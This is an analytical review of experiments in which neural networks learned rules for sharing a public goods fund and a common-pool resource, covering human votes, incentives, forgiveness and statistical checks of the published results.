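The vote worked as a lottery. If three of the four players chose A, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing with A again, as if one of the four ballots had been drawn at random and followed. Under simple majority voting, a single ballot matters only when the other three are closely divided, so a player who thinks the result is settled has no reason to think hard about her choice. In the lottery, every ballot changes the chance by 25 percentage points, whatever the others do, so a player always does best to vote for the referee she prefers.

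Koster and colleagues report vote shares as percentages of individual ballots, so a share of 60 per cent for the learned rule doesn't mean that it won in 60 per cent of groups.

The four votes from one group are not independent. If one player happens to free ride through the ten rounds with referee B, all four may remember B as the worse referee. Suppose 100 groups cast 400 votes between two equally popular rules. If every vote were independent, chance would typically move the result about 2.5 points away from 50 per cent. If the members of each group always agreed, the 400 votes would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the typical error would be 5 points. An ordinary test on 400 votes would then too often find a preference where none exists.

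Koster and colleagues avoided this with a permutation test. They shuffled the data 10,000 times, randomly flipping votes between HCRM and its rival while preserving how much the members of each group agreed. The P value is the proportion of shuffles in which HCRM did at least as well as it did in the actual vote. A small P value means that such a good result would be rare if people had no preference.

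### The votes

HCRM won all three contests. In the published study, Koster and colleagues report that it took 66.2 per cent of the votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8 per cent against libertarian and 54.5 per cent against liberal egalitarian, each with a P value below 0.001. They had recruited more people for the contest with liberal egalitarian because the simulations predicted a close race. The preprint breaks the votes down by endowment:

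| Endowments | HCRM against strict egalitarian | HCRM against libertarian | HCRM against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 84 of 148 (57%) | 92 of 148 (62%) | 162 of 372 (44%) |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 121 of 172 (70%) | 96 of 144 (67%) | 172 of 332 (52%) |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 93 of 148 (63%) | 91 of 156 (58%) | 191 of 328 (58%) |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 99 of 144 (69%) | 92 of 160 (58%) | 186 of 364 (51%) |
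| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 116 of 164 (71%) | 79 of 132 (60%) | 240 of 372 (65%) |
| All groups | 513 of 776 (66%) | 450 of 740 (61%) | 951 of 1,768 (54%) |

The published text gives the last total as 951 of 1,744, or 54.5 per cent, but the rows add up to 1,768, which would make it 53.8 per cent. The difference is too small to change the result. Koster and colleagues have put the data and analysis code online.

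HCRM's wins over strict egalitarian and libertarian are solid, since it was ahead at every level of inequality. The result against liberal egalitarian is less clear. Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions, where HCRM received 47.4 per cent of the vote, and concluded that there was no reliable difference. Their P value of 0.897 comes from a one-tailed test of whether HCRM had won. It means that about nine in ten random shuffles of the data gave HCRM at least 47.4 per cent, so the result leans towards liberal egalitarian rather than indicating a tie. The preprint gives the same vote share with a P value of 0.19, apparently from a two-tailed test.

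Combining the two conditions also hides a difference between them. With endowments of 10, 4, 4, 4, HCRM was slightly ahead, but with 10, 2, 2, 2 it got only 43.5 per cent of 372 votes. A simple two-sided test on those votes gives a P value of about 0.01, but it ignores the grouping, and one low result among 15 is less surprising than one on its own. Still, people in the most unequal groups probably preferred liberal egalitarian. The team's simulations had also pointed to it as the best rule for that condition.

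At the other end of the table, where everyone has 10 coins, contributing half the coins and contributing half the endowment are the same thing. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules therefore become one rule, which pays everyone 1.6 times their own contribution. Two separate sets of people compared HCRM with that rule and gave HCRM similar shares of the vote, 60 and 65 per cent, or 319 of 504 votes together. These equal groups account for most of HCRM's lead over liberal egalitarian, its strongest rival. HCRM led by 134 votes overall, and 108 of them, about four fifths, came from equal groups. Without those groups, HCRM's share drops to 711 of 1,396 votes, or 50.9 per cent. When endowments differed, then, voters as a whole were split almost evenly between the two rules, although liberal egalitarian can be stated in a sentence and HCRM took a neural network to find.

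The simulations with virtual voters had predicted almost none of this variation. HCRM beat liberal egalitarian with 51.0 to 51.9 per cent of the virtual votes in every condition, including those where real people gave it 43.5 and 64.5 per cent. People in equal groups evidently liked something about HCRM that the voting formula didn't capture.

### What HCRM rewards

HCRM mostly follows the liberal egalitarian idea of paying people according to the share of their endowment they contributed, but it departs from this idea at low contributions. Koster and colleagues found that the rule returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their endowment.

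Liberal egalitarian pays nothing to a player who gives nothing, so a complete free rider does badly under both rules. The rules differ in how they treat token contributions. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, three contribute everything and the fourth contributes 3. The fund is 52.8 coins. Liberal egalitarian pays the three full contributors 16 coins each and the fourth player 4.8, so she ends with 11.8 after adding the 7 she kept. If a rule treated her 3 coins as nothing, she would end with only 7, and each of the others would get 17.6. HCRM shifts the payouts in this direction, but not quite as far, since its shares are never exactly zero.

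This makes HCRM a form of punishment, but it costs the group less than the fines in Fehr and Gächter's experiments because nobody pays to punish and the coins withheld from one player go to the others.

The threshold can't be absolute, because HCRM always pays out the whole fund. If all four players have 10 coins and contribute 2 each, the fund is 12.8 coins, and a rule that treats identical players identically must return 3.2 to each of them, just as an equal split would. A player who contributes less than half therefore gets a smaller share of the fund only if somebody else contributes more.

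Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing social dilemmas prefer rules that can sanction free riders. The best evidence comes from groups with equal endowments, where about 63 per cent of voters chose HCRM. In those groups, HCRM and the proportional rule both reward contributions, and the main difference is that HCRM cuts the payout to low contributors more sharply. When endowments are unequal, HCRM differs from its rivals in several ways at once, so the votes don't show which difference mattered to voters. No experiment in the study tested the claim directly by adding a threshold to the liberal egalitarian rule and changing nothing else.

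The same threshold appeared when Balaguer and colleagues, a group that included many of the same researchers, trained a rule by another method. In each cycle, groups played two games under the same version of the rule and voted for the one they preferred. Since the rule was the same both times, the votes reflected which outcomes people liked. A small network learned to predict the votes from the full record of each game, without a preset voting formula. The rule then trained in simulated elections against copies of itself instead of a separate rival.

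After seven cycles and 1,656 participants, the rule resembled HCRM. Balaguer and colleagues describe it as having a threshold below which a contribution counts as defection. The rule grew harsher as training went on. In one case with endowments of 10, 8, 8, 8, where the head player contributed nothing and the tail players contributed only 2 coins, the head player's share of the fund fell from about 17 per cent under the fourth cycle's version to 6.1 per cent under the final version. New participants gave the final rule 54.3 per cent of their votes against liberal egalitarian. The P value was just under 0.06, narrowly missing the usual standard of 0.05, so the vote on its own is weak evidence that people preferred the rule. The rule's resemblance to HCRM is better evidence that the threshold did not come from the voting formula used to train HCRM, although the game was the same and the networks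 were similar.

### People as referees

A person might also do better than any fixed formula. In a final experiment, Koster and colleagues had 61 people act as referee and paid them £2 for every vote they won. All of them had played the game before. They completed a tutorial and a 14-question quiz, then refereed three practice games with virtual players. After each practice game, they learned how many votes they would have won against HCRM's way of sharing the same fund. They retook the quiz after a refresher and averaged 94.6 per cent, so most of them understood the task.

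Each referee then shared out the fund for one group of new players with endowments of 10, 4, 4, 4, and the same group also played a game under HCRM. In the published study, 62.4 per cent voted for HCRM (63.3 per cent in the preprint). According to the preprint, players dropped out of 18 of the 61 games. In the 43 games where all four players stayed, 62.2 per cent voted for HCRM, so the drop-outs don't explain the result.

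Speed doesn't explain the votes either, since HCRM took 40 seconds per decision and the human referees took 33. The team had delayed HCRM's decisions by times sampled from human referees in a pilot, because a computer can divide a fund instantly and players might have voted for the shorter wait.

The human referees were too cautious. They were less willing than HCRM to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who had little but contributed most of it. The referees' payouts depended less on contributions than HCRM's did, so their players had less reason to contribute. Yet the referees, unlike HCRM, could remember earlier rounds and distinguish a player who repeatedly contributed too little from one who had done so only once.

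Koster and colleagues consider these referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. The comparison is weaker than that suggests, because the referees had only three practice games, while HCRM trained on about 20 million simulated votes. The referees also had to improvise every payout by hand under time pressure, without a suggested formula. With the same endowments, liberal egalitarian was almost as popular as HCRM, taking 48 per cent of the votes against it, while the referees took 38 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that HCRM beats briefly trained people who decide round by round, but not that people can't write a rule as popular as HCRM.

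### What the votes measure

People mostly voted for the referee who paid them more. A player's own relative payout was the only measure that predicted votes in all four contests between HCRM and another algorithm. The group's total contribution didn't reliably predict votes in any of them once the analysis accounted for players' own payouts. Koster and colleagues also tried adding the Gini coefficient and the payouts to other players, but these versions fitted the votes less well.

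After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which one was fairer and which would make everyone better off. Answers to every question except the one about leniency correlated with the votes, but the answer about which referee would make "you individually" better off was by far the strongest predictor. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, though not entirely, self-interested. Since the questions came after the vote, some players may have chosen answers that justified their vote.

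Some of people's apparent concern with relative payout may have been an ordinary interest in money. Koster and colleagues take the finding to mean that people judged a referee's generosity against what they had started with. But for any one player, relative payout is the payout in coins divided by a fixed number, so the two measures always rise and fall together. The analysis can separate them only by comparing players with different endowments, and those players' coins weren't all worth the same amount of money. To keep the stakes similar, the team paid more per coin in groups with smaller endowments. If the rate was exactly inverse to the total endowment, a coin in a 10, 2, 2, 2 group was worth two and a half times as much as a coin in a group where everyone had 10.

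Self-interest also makes it hard to read the votes as judgments about fairness. Cappelen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 96 students. They modelled each student's proposal as the share she believed fair plus an extra amount for herself, which shrinks the more she cares about fairness. The extra was often large, and 75 of the 96 asked for more than any of the three ideals allowed. In the voting study, three of the four voters in every unequal group were tail players. A tail player who believes in liberal egalitarianism and one who only wants more coins would both tend to favour a rule that pays tail players well.

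Still, a rule couldn't win just by giving them the fund. The rule trained on rational players gave them nearly all of it, but lost to HCRM because the head player soon stopped contributing. The votes therefore reflect both how a rule divided the fund and how large the fund was.

The screens and the practice rounds may also have affected the votes. The screens presented every payout as a referee's change to an equal split. Under strict egalitarian, the amounts before and after were identical, so players saw a referee who did nothing. They had also just played ten practice rounds under the same equal split, and may have been tired of it. Koster and colleagues ran a check in which players also went through a block of libertarian rounds before meeting the referees. They say that HCRM still won in every condition they tried, but they don't give the figures. This check addresses the practice rounds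 but not the referee who seemed to do nothing. The contests with libertarian and liberal egalitarian avoid that remaining problem, since both referees visibly moved coins.

Players also had little time to learn the rules. Ten rounds gave each of them ten payouts, which depended on what three other people did as well as on the rule. Someone who contributed generously throughout might never have found out what happened to a player who gave 3 coins out of 10, unless another member of the group did so. Players were therefore comparing two short experiences. Koster and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would have responded differently if someone had explained the rules to them in words. They also never told players that one of the referees was a machine, and they acknowledge that players who knew might have preferred a human for that reason alone.

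## Which rule kept a shared resource from running out?

Koster and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for sharing a common pool that a group can permanently exhaust. Their first experiment compared it with three hand-written rules, using human participants.

### How the pool grows and shrinks

In round *t* the pool holds *Rₜ* units, up to its maximum of 200, and player *i* returns *cᵢ,ₜ* of the *eᵢ,ₜ* units in her offer. Returned units grow at the rate *r* = 0.4, so the next round starts with

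*Rₜ₊₁* = min(200, *Rₜ* − the sum of all offers + (1 + *r*) × the sum of all returns).

Here *r* is the growth rate, so the multiplier is 1 + *r*, or 1.4, whereas in the public goods game *r* stood for the multiplier itself.

A sample screen in Koster and colleagues' preprint shows how fast the pool can fall. The rule offers each of the four players 50 units, which empties the pool, and they return 14, 0, 0 and 28. These 42 units grow to 58.8, which is all the pool holds for the next round. The players have kept 158 units between them. Even if they returned everything they were offered from then on, the pool would take four rounds to refill.

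How much can a group keep without shrinking the pool? If the rule offers the whole pool and the players together keep a fraction *k* of it, the pool is multiplied by (1 + *r*)(1 − *k*) every round. It stays the same size when that product is 1, which gives

*k* = *r*/(1 + *r*) = 0.4/1.4 = 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

This share is worth about 57 units a round from a full pool, but only 17 from a pool of 58.8. A group that always keeps half shrinks the pool by 30 per cent a round and has less than one unit left after 15 rounds. It ends with about 330 units in total, instead of the nearly 2,300 it could have had over 40 rounds. Keeping less than two sevenths of a full pool gains nothing, because the pool can't grow beyond 200 units.

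A single player's best choice is harder to calculate because it depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose the rule makes equal offers and the pool is below its maximum. If she returns one more unit, the pool gains 1.4 units and her next offer rises by 0.35. If everyone always keeps two sevenths of each offer, she gets an extra 0.1 units a round and needs ten rounds to recover the unit she returned. If the others keep everything, she gets only the 0.35. Koster and colleagues call the general problem intractable.

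The players did not know how many rounds there would be, and they earned money only for the rounds up to a randomly chosen one. A unit kept in round 1 was sure to count, while a unit kept in round 40 had one chance in 40 of counting. This discouraged players from waiting until the last round to take everything, but also gave them a reason to take more early on.

### Equal, proportional and mixed offers

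All three hand-written rules offer the whole pool every round. They begin with equal offers and from then on use one formula:

*eᵢ,ₜ* = *w* × *Rₜ*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *Rₜ* × *cᵢ,ₜ₋₁*/(the sum of all returns in round *t* − 1).

The number *w* sets how equal the offers are (it is unrelated to the *w* in the voting study's formula). Under the equal rule, *w* = 1 and everyone gets a quarter of the pool. Under the proportional rule, *w* = 0 and each player's share of the pool matches her share of the last round's returns. The mixed rule has *w* = 0.5.

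After the sample round, the equal rule would offer each player 14.7 of the 58.8 units. The proportional rule would offer 39.2 units to the player who returned 28, 19.6 to the one who returned 14, and nothing to the other two. The mixed rule would offer the first player 26.95 units, the second 17.15, and the other two 7.35 each.

The equal rule fails because it keeps supplying players who return nothing. The more of them there are, the more the others must return to hold the pool steady:

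| Players who keep everything | Equal rule: share the others must return | Mixed rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| One | 95% | 82% | 71% |
| Two | Impossible | 95% | 71% |
| Three | Impossible | Impossible | 71% |

Under the equal rule, two complete free riders take half the pool out every round, and the other half can grow to only 70 per cent of the previous total. Under the mixed rule, the pool can survive two free riders, but only if the other two players give up almost everything.

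The proportional rule can keep the pool going with a single contributor, because a player who returns nothing receives no offer in the next round. Without an offer, she has nothing to return, so keeping everything for one round shuts her out for the rest of the game. Koster and colleagues call this a poverty trap.

A player can also fall into the trap while returning most of what she gets. Suppose three players always return 80 per cent and the fourth always returns 60 per cent. After one round she is offered three quarters of what each of the others is offered, after two rounds nine sixteenths, and so on. After ten rounds she receives less than 2 per cent of the pool, about 4 units out of 200, and after 15 less than one unit. The game accepted only whole units, so at that point she can't return anything and is out. To regain her place before that, she would have to return a larger fraction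 than the others, from a much smaller offer.

### The experiment

Koster and colleagues recruited 640 people online and split them into 160 groups of four. They randomly assigned each group one of three hand-written rules or the learned rule, with 40 groups per rule. The players saw the size of the pool and everyone's offers and returns, but in this experiment nobody explained the rule to them. The team excluded games in which someone dropped out, about a tenth of the total.

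The results were as follows:

| | Equal | Mixed | Proportional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that lasted 40 rounds with at least one active player | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Games that lasted 40 rounds with all four active | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 | None | Probably 22 of 40 |
| Average Gini coefficient of what players kept | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | Just under 0.4 | Just over 0.2 |
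| Chance that a game under the learned rule had the higher surplus | 91% | 78% | 71% | – |

The proportional rule did about as well as the learned one at keeping the pool from running out. The pool survived in 60 per cent of games under the proportional rule and 65 per cent under the learned one, and Koster and colleagues found no reliable difference in how long it lasted. But the learned rule kept more people in the game, while no game under the proportional rule still had all four players at the end.

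It is slightly unclear how many more games the learned rule finished with all four players. Koster and colleagues write that 65 per cent of its games lasted to the end with at least one player, and that "55% of these" had all four. Read literally, this means 55 per cent of 26 games, which is not a whole number. But 55 per cent of 40 games is exactly 22, so the percentage most likely refers to all 40. The mixed rule kept all four players in 12 games, so 22 would be clearly better, while the literal reading would give about 14, which is hardly better. The learned rule did not reliably beat the mixed one on the average number of active players over the whole game.

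The learned rule produced a higher surplus than each of the others. The last row of the table converts the study's test statistics into probabilities. A game picked at random from the learned rule's 40 has about a 71 per cent chance of having a higher surplus than one picked at random from the proportional rule's 40, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance (P = 0.001).

Koster and colleagues also put the gap at about 150 per cent, which would make the learned rule's average surplus two and a half times the proportional rule's. They show the averages only as dots in a plot, and the ratio is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. A game of 40 rounds can yield at most about 2,430 units, with 57 in each of the first 39 rounds and the full 200 in the last. If the ratio is right, the proportional rule averaged at most about 970 units, although 24 of its 40 games lasted to the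 end. This is possible if the surviving pools were small or the survivors kept too little. The figure would be easier to believe if it meant one and a half times. The data are public, so anyone can recompute the ratio, but the ranking of the rules is safer to rely on.

There is some evidence that survivors kept too little. A full pool yields 57 units a round however few people share it, so a lone survivor could earn as much as four players combined. But in simulated games, Koster and colleagues found that players who had the pool to themselves returned more than five sevenths on average, and any growth above the 200-unit limit was lost. When all four virtual players were still active, they returned close to the ideal five sevenths under the learned rule, but far too little under the equal and mixed rules.

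With four players, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.75, its value when one player has everything, so the proportional rule's value of almost 0.4 is more than half the maximum. The low values for the equal and mixed rules mostly reflect collapsed pools. A higher surplus went with more inequality in the proportional games, but with less in the learned rule's games that lasted to the end (a correlation of −0.5). Koster and colleagues find this striking because they never trained the rule to produce equality. One likely reason is that nobody dropped out of the economy in the best of these games, which would both raise the surplus and make the shares more equal.

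Selfishness may not be the only cause of the collapse under equal sharing. Some groups may have emptied the pool before they understood how it grew. Nobody told these players that they could keep 29 per cent, and they had one game to work it out. *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026) reports that most people struggle to learn to use a shared resource sustainably, even when their partners are willing to cooperate.

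The failures of equal and proportional sharing also appear in a simulation without human players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates players on a network in which neighbours share many small, overlapping pools. Players change strategy according to a formula based on what they and others earn. Equal sharing reduced cooperation to almost nothing. Proportional sharing held it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65, while a learned rule raised it to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. This suggests that the failures come from the payoffs and not from something peculiar to online participants. The evidence is only partly independent, though, because the simulation was designed with a poverty trap, in which players whose resources fall below a minimum can't contribute.

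Koster and colleagues used their own virtual players to look beyond 40 rounds, simulating 512 games of up to 1,000 rounds for each rule. The pool lasted 271 rounds on average under the learned rule, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The spread was almost as wide as the average in each case (251 rounds for the learned rule), so many pools still ran out early. The virtual players had learned from games of 40 rounds, so their behaviour in round 300 is largely guesswork. The simulations were much more accurate within 40 rounds, where the results of the human games fell within the predicted range for every rule.

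### What the learned rule does

The hand-written rules divide a pool of 20 units in the same proportions as a pool of 200. The learned rule instead concentrated its offers on some players when the pool was low and made the offers more equal as the pool filled.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that the rule responds to the size of the pool. A full pool usually means that everyone has been returning a lot, and a rule based only on returns would then make fairly equal offers too. To separate the two, Koster and colleagues ran games with virtual players in which they multiplied the network's pool-size input by numbers between 0.1 and 6 and left its other inputs unchanged. When the input was 90 per cent below the true size, the offers became about as unequal as under the proportional rule. When it was above the true size, the offers became more equal, so the pool size itself does affect how the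 rule shares.

The arithmetic of the pool suggests why this works. A full pool of 200 units can recover even when everyone receives an equal offer and one player contributes little. If three players return 90 per cent of their offers and the fourth returns only 20 per cent, the pool still refills completely. When the pool is low, equal offers can shrink it further. Suppose it holds 58.8 units, as after the sample round, and the two players who returned something now return 80 per cent of their offers, while the other two again return nothing. Equal offers would shrink the pool to 33 units, while offers only to the two contributors would raise it to 66.

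The learned rule also excluded players, which Koster and colleagues define as offering a player less than one unit. These exclusions were frequent but typically lasted between one and five rounds, whereas a player who gave nothing back under the proportional rule was excluded permanently. After an exclusion, the learned rule made the player a generous offer, presumably because a player who comes back to almost nothing can't contribute much and will soon be excluded again.

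Koster and colleagues describe these exclusions as sanctions on players who defect by keeping what they should have returned. That seems right for many of the exclusions, but their preprint also shows that the learned rule excluded some players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The rule has a memory, so it may have been responding to earlier rounds, or it may have been saving a scarce pool for players who returned even more. These exclusions could also be a quirk of the training. A player shut out after a good contribution would find it hard to understand why.

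The learned rule in the first experiment both adjusted to the pool's size and readmitted excluded players, so the experiment doesn't show how much each behavior contributed. Koster and colleagues later wrote the dependence on pool size into a simple formula, the interpolating rule, to test how well it would work without the network.

### Forgiveness in repeated games

Game theorists have studied a similar choice between permanent and temporary punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players meet again and again, and each can either cooperate, which costs her something and benefits the other more, or defect. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated a version in which the players take turns and sometimes make the opposite move by mistake. Their 26 strategies included these three:

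- Grim cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for ever.
- Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.
- Forgiver defects once after a defection, and then cooperates again whatever the other player did in the meantime.

The three strategies differ in how they recover from mistakes. When cooperating gives the other player three times the points it takes from the cooperator, two Grim players earn 28.1 points each over a game, because the first mistake ends their cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players earn 104.5 each, because after a mistake they retaliate until another mistake happens to end it. Two Forgivers recover within three rounds and earn 174.8 each.

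Zagorsky and colleagues then let the more successful strategies spread through a simulated population. In 77 per cent of runs, the population settled on a cooperative mixture that was about 83 per cent Forgivers. Forgiving was an advantage when there was enough future cooperation to preserve. When cooperating produced a benefit only twice as large as what the cooperator gave up, the population settled on a cooperative mixture in just 33 per cent of runs, and Grim took over in 52 per cent.

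The proportional rule treats a player who returns nothing as Grim would, a comparison Koster and colleagues also make. Real players also make mistakes. The first time a player in the study let the 90 seconds for a decision run out, the game recorded the slider's current position as her choice. Others may have kept everything once to see what happened. The proportional rule punishes such a mistake or experiment as harshly as deliberate free riding, and the group loses a possible contributor for the rest of the game.

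Koster and colleagues liken the learned rule to generous tit-for-tat, which *The Condition for Generous Trust* describes as punishing a defector only with a certain probability. Forgiver is a closer match in one respect, because the learned rule involves no chance and readmits players after a limited punishment. However, the learned rule may exclude players for several rounds, while Forgiver retaliates once.

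The comparison is limited because the designer isn't a player. When Forgiver defects, both sides lose the benefit of that round's cooperation, but when the designer withholds an offer, the units can go to someone else or stay in the pool. Punishment therefore harms the group much less. But players can exploit forgiveness in both games. Someone who always defects earns 148.4 points against Forgiver, which loses 36.1, and a player in the common-pool game can just as easily keep a generous offer for themselves.

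The learned rule also lacks the clarity that helped tit-for-tat. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which tit-for-tat won. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* recounts his finding that successful strategies never defect first, but they do retaliate, they forgive, and they are clear to the other player. The learned rule opens with equal offers, withholds offers and later restores them, but players could only guess what it would do next.

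### How the game differs from a fishery

In a classic commons, people decide for themselves how much to take. *Collective action and cooperation among users of common-pool resources* describes an online experiment in which participants set their own extraction rates and could see the level of the resource and what their neighbours did. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their players, by contrast, could keep only what the designer had first offered them, and they compare these offers to extraction quotas.

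The game gives the designer a great deal of power because the program records exactly what everyone returned and can automatically cut off a free rider. On a real fishing ground, somebody has to find out who has overfished and then keep that person's boat out of the water. The successful communities in Ostrom's research relied on monitors for part of this work.

The pool also grows only through the players. Units that they receive and then return grow by 40 per cent, while units that the rule holds back do not grow. A fishery manager can close a depleted fishery and let the remaining fish breed, but a designer who closed this pool would gain nothing and would have to rebuild it through the players. The game is therefore closer to the start-up fund that Koster and colleagues mention, where money grows only if founders borrow it and pay it back. The lack of growth in held units also helps to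 explain why the best hand-written rules in the pilot games never kept a reserve.

How fast the resource regrows also matters. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* presents a model in which self-interested users preserve a resource that regrows fast enough, so there is no dilemma, but slower growth leads to depletion. Koster and colleagues tested people only at a growth rate of 40 per cent a round. In their simulations, a higher rate or a larger pool raised the learned rule's surplus and reduced inequality. When they lowered these numbers, every rule did worse by about the same amount.

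## How do people change their play under a learned rule?

The three hand-written rules from the 2022 voting study are a useful starting point for seeing how far incentives explain what people do. Their incentives are easy to calculate, and HCRM, the study's learned rule, resembles one of these rules.

### What one more coin earns

A player gets back 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes under strict egalitarian sharing, and 1.6 under libertarian sharing. If she cares only about her own coins, she contributes nothing under strict egalitarian sharing and everything under libertarian sharing.

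Under liberal egalitarian sharing, which divides the fund according to the fraction of her endowment each player gave, the answer depends on who is giving. Suppose the endowments are 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the three tail players give everything. If the head player gives *c* coins, her payout is

1.6 × (12 + *c*) × (*c*/10) / (3 + *c*/10).

If she gives nothing, she ends the round with her original 10 coins. If she gives all 10, the fund is 35.2 coins, all four players have given the same fraction, and each gets 8.8, so she loses 1.2 coins. Giving any amount in between also leaves her with less than 10.

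A tail player has the opposite incentive. Suppose the head player gives nothing and the other two tail players give everything. If the third tail player gives *c* coins, the fund is 1.6 × (8 + *c*), and her share of it is (*c*/4) / (2 + *c*/4), which simplifies to *c*/(8 + *c*). Her payout is therefore 1.6*c*, so each coin she gives returns 1.6 coins, as it would under the libertarian rule. When the head player keeps everything and the tail players give everything, no player can gain by changing only her own choice.

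The head player's incentive also depends on how much the tail players have. If they all give everything, her results are these:

| Endowment of each tail player | Head player ends with 10 coins if she gives nothing, or, if she gives everything, with |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 16.0 |

Giving everything pays only if each tail player has more than 5 coins.

### What players did

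In the first experiment of their 2022 study, Koster and colleagues measured contributions under the three hand-written rules among 756 players in groups of four. Each tail player received 2, 4 or 10 coins a round. Head players' contributions fell over the ten rounds under strict egalitarian sharing and rose under libertarian sharing, regardless of how many coins the tail players received.

Both trends match the incentives, but a purely selfish player who understood the rule would have contributed either nothing or the maximum from the start. These players had to learn each rule by playing under it, and many probably cared about more than their own coins. The trends were also modest, with the round number accounting for between 1 and 7 per cent of the variation in head players' contributions. The rest had other sources, such as differences between people.

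Under liberal egalitarian sharing, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute more. The head player's contributions stayed roughly flat, although her incentive was to give nothing. One possible reason is that giving costs her little under this rule. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, giving everything costs her 1.2 coins and earns the three tail players 7.2 coins in total. Under strict egalitarian sharing, the same gift would cost her 6 coins and earn them 12. For every coin she loses, the others gain 6 under liberal egalitarian sharing but only 2 under strict egalitarian sharing, so even a head player with a mild concern for the group might keep contributing.

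The trend could also look flat partly because the sample was small, and a test on so few people can easily miss a modest trend. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that only 27 head players faced tail players with 2 coins under this rule, and 34 faced tail players with 4.

Head players also contributed less under liberal egalitarian sharing when the tail players were poorer. Koster and colleagues conclude that inequality dampened productivity, and they compare the result to earlier findings that unequal endowments can affect contributions, especially when people's attention is drawn to the inequality. But the table above suggests a simpler explanation. Giving everything cost the head player 3.6 coins when the tail players had 2 coins each and earned her 6 when they had 10 each, so she had a reason to contribute less when they were poorer, even if she didn't notice or mind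 the inequality.

The other two rules can test this explanation because a coin given under them earns its giver the same amount whatever the others have. If only incentives matter, the tail players' endowments should make no difference to the head player. They made none under strict egalitarian sharing, but the two versions of the study disagree about libertarian sharing. The preprint reports that head players gave less when the others were poorer (P < 0.001), while the published version reports that the effect was not significant (P = 0.069). Incentives can therefore explain the clearest result, but inequality may also have had its own effect.

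Players' growing experience is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the falling and rising trends. It might have contributed to the rise in this experiment, because the figures for strict egalitarian sharing came from the practice rounds, which everyone played first, and the team did not vary the order of the later games. But Koster and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in the main voting experiment, where they did vary the order.

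### How a threshold changes the calculation

A simplified version of HCRM shows how its threshold, at about half a player's endowment, affects incentives. This version treats any contribution below half the endowment as zero and otherwise follows liberal egalitarian sharing. The table shows how many coins a player who starts with 10 has at the end of the round if the other three contribute everything. The others also start with 10 coins each in the middle two columns, and with 4 each in the last two.

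| Her contribution | Others have 10: no threshold | Others have 10: threshold | Others have 4: no threshold | Others have 4: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The threshold makes a small contribution worse than none. Without it, a cautious player in an equal group can give 4 coins and get back more than she gave. Under the threshold, she gets nothing back if she gives 4 coins, but 8 coins if she gives 5. Players who would otherwise give a small amount have to choose between giving nothing and giving at least half their coins.

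The threshold removes the compromises for the head player in the unequal group, but she still ends with more coins if she gives nothing (10) than if she gives everything (8.8). So a threshold alone wouldn't give a selfish head player a reason to contribute when the tail players are poor and generous.

The threshold has a stronger effect when everyone is giving little. Suppose four players have 10 coins each and all give 3. Because their contributions are the same, the simplified rule splits the fund of 19.2 coins equally, and each player ends with 11.8. If one of them gives 5 instead, she alone passes the threshold, receives the whole fund of 22.4 coins and ends with 27.4. The next player then has a reason to pass the threshold too. HCRM's payouts change more smoothly, but in their preprint Koster and colleagues also note that the rule gives head and tail players a strong incentive to compete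 to contribute more.

The results of the human games fit this account. HCRM was better than its rivals at combining low inequality with a high surplus, defined in this study as everyone's total earnings divided by their total endowments. But as with the votes, these results can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of HCRM's other features.

### Do generous offers persuade people to return more?

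Koster and colleagues suggest that the learned rule in the 2025 common-pool study used generous offers to coax players into returning more.

Their evidence is an analysis of time lags. For each rule, they used regression to relate the offer a player received in one round to what she returned in that round, the four rounds before it and the four after. The regression gives each of these nine rounds a weight, which measures how closely the amount she returned in that round is associated with the offer.

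Under the proportional rule, only the weight for the previous round is large, as the rule's formula implies, because a player's last return determines her share of the pool. The equal and mixed rules show a weaker version of this pattern. Under the learned rule, the largest weight is for the current round. Koster and colleagues take this to mean that the offer predicts the return, not the other way round.

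Players return more when the rule offers them more. The return can't have caused the offer in the same round, because the offer comes first. But the correlation doesn't show that a generous offer makes a player more cooperative, because the offer also limits how much she can return. A player who always returns 70 per cent gives back 7 units when the rule offers her 10, and 35 when it offers her 50. Her returns follow the offers perfectly, although larger offers don't make her more cooperative. If they did, she would return a larger fraction of the larger offer, say 5 units out of 10 but 40 out of 50.

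A rule that ignored the players and made random offers would probably also give the current round the largest weight. Past returns would not help predict a random offer, but the current return would help a lot because it is part of that offer. The proportional rule avoids this pattern only because the previous return already accounts for most of the offer, so the current one adds little. Koster and colleagues recorded some pilot games in which a rule divided the pool at random, so someone could check this directly.

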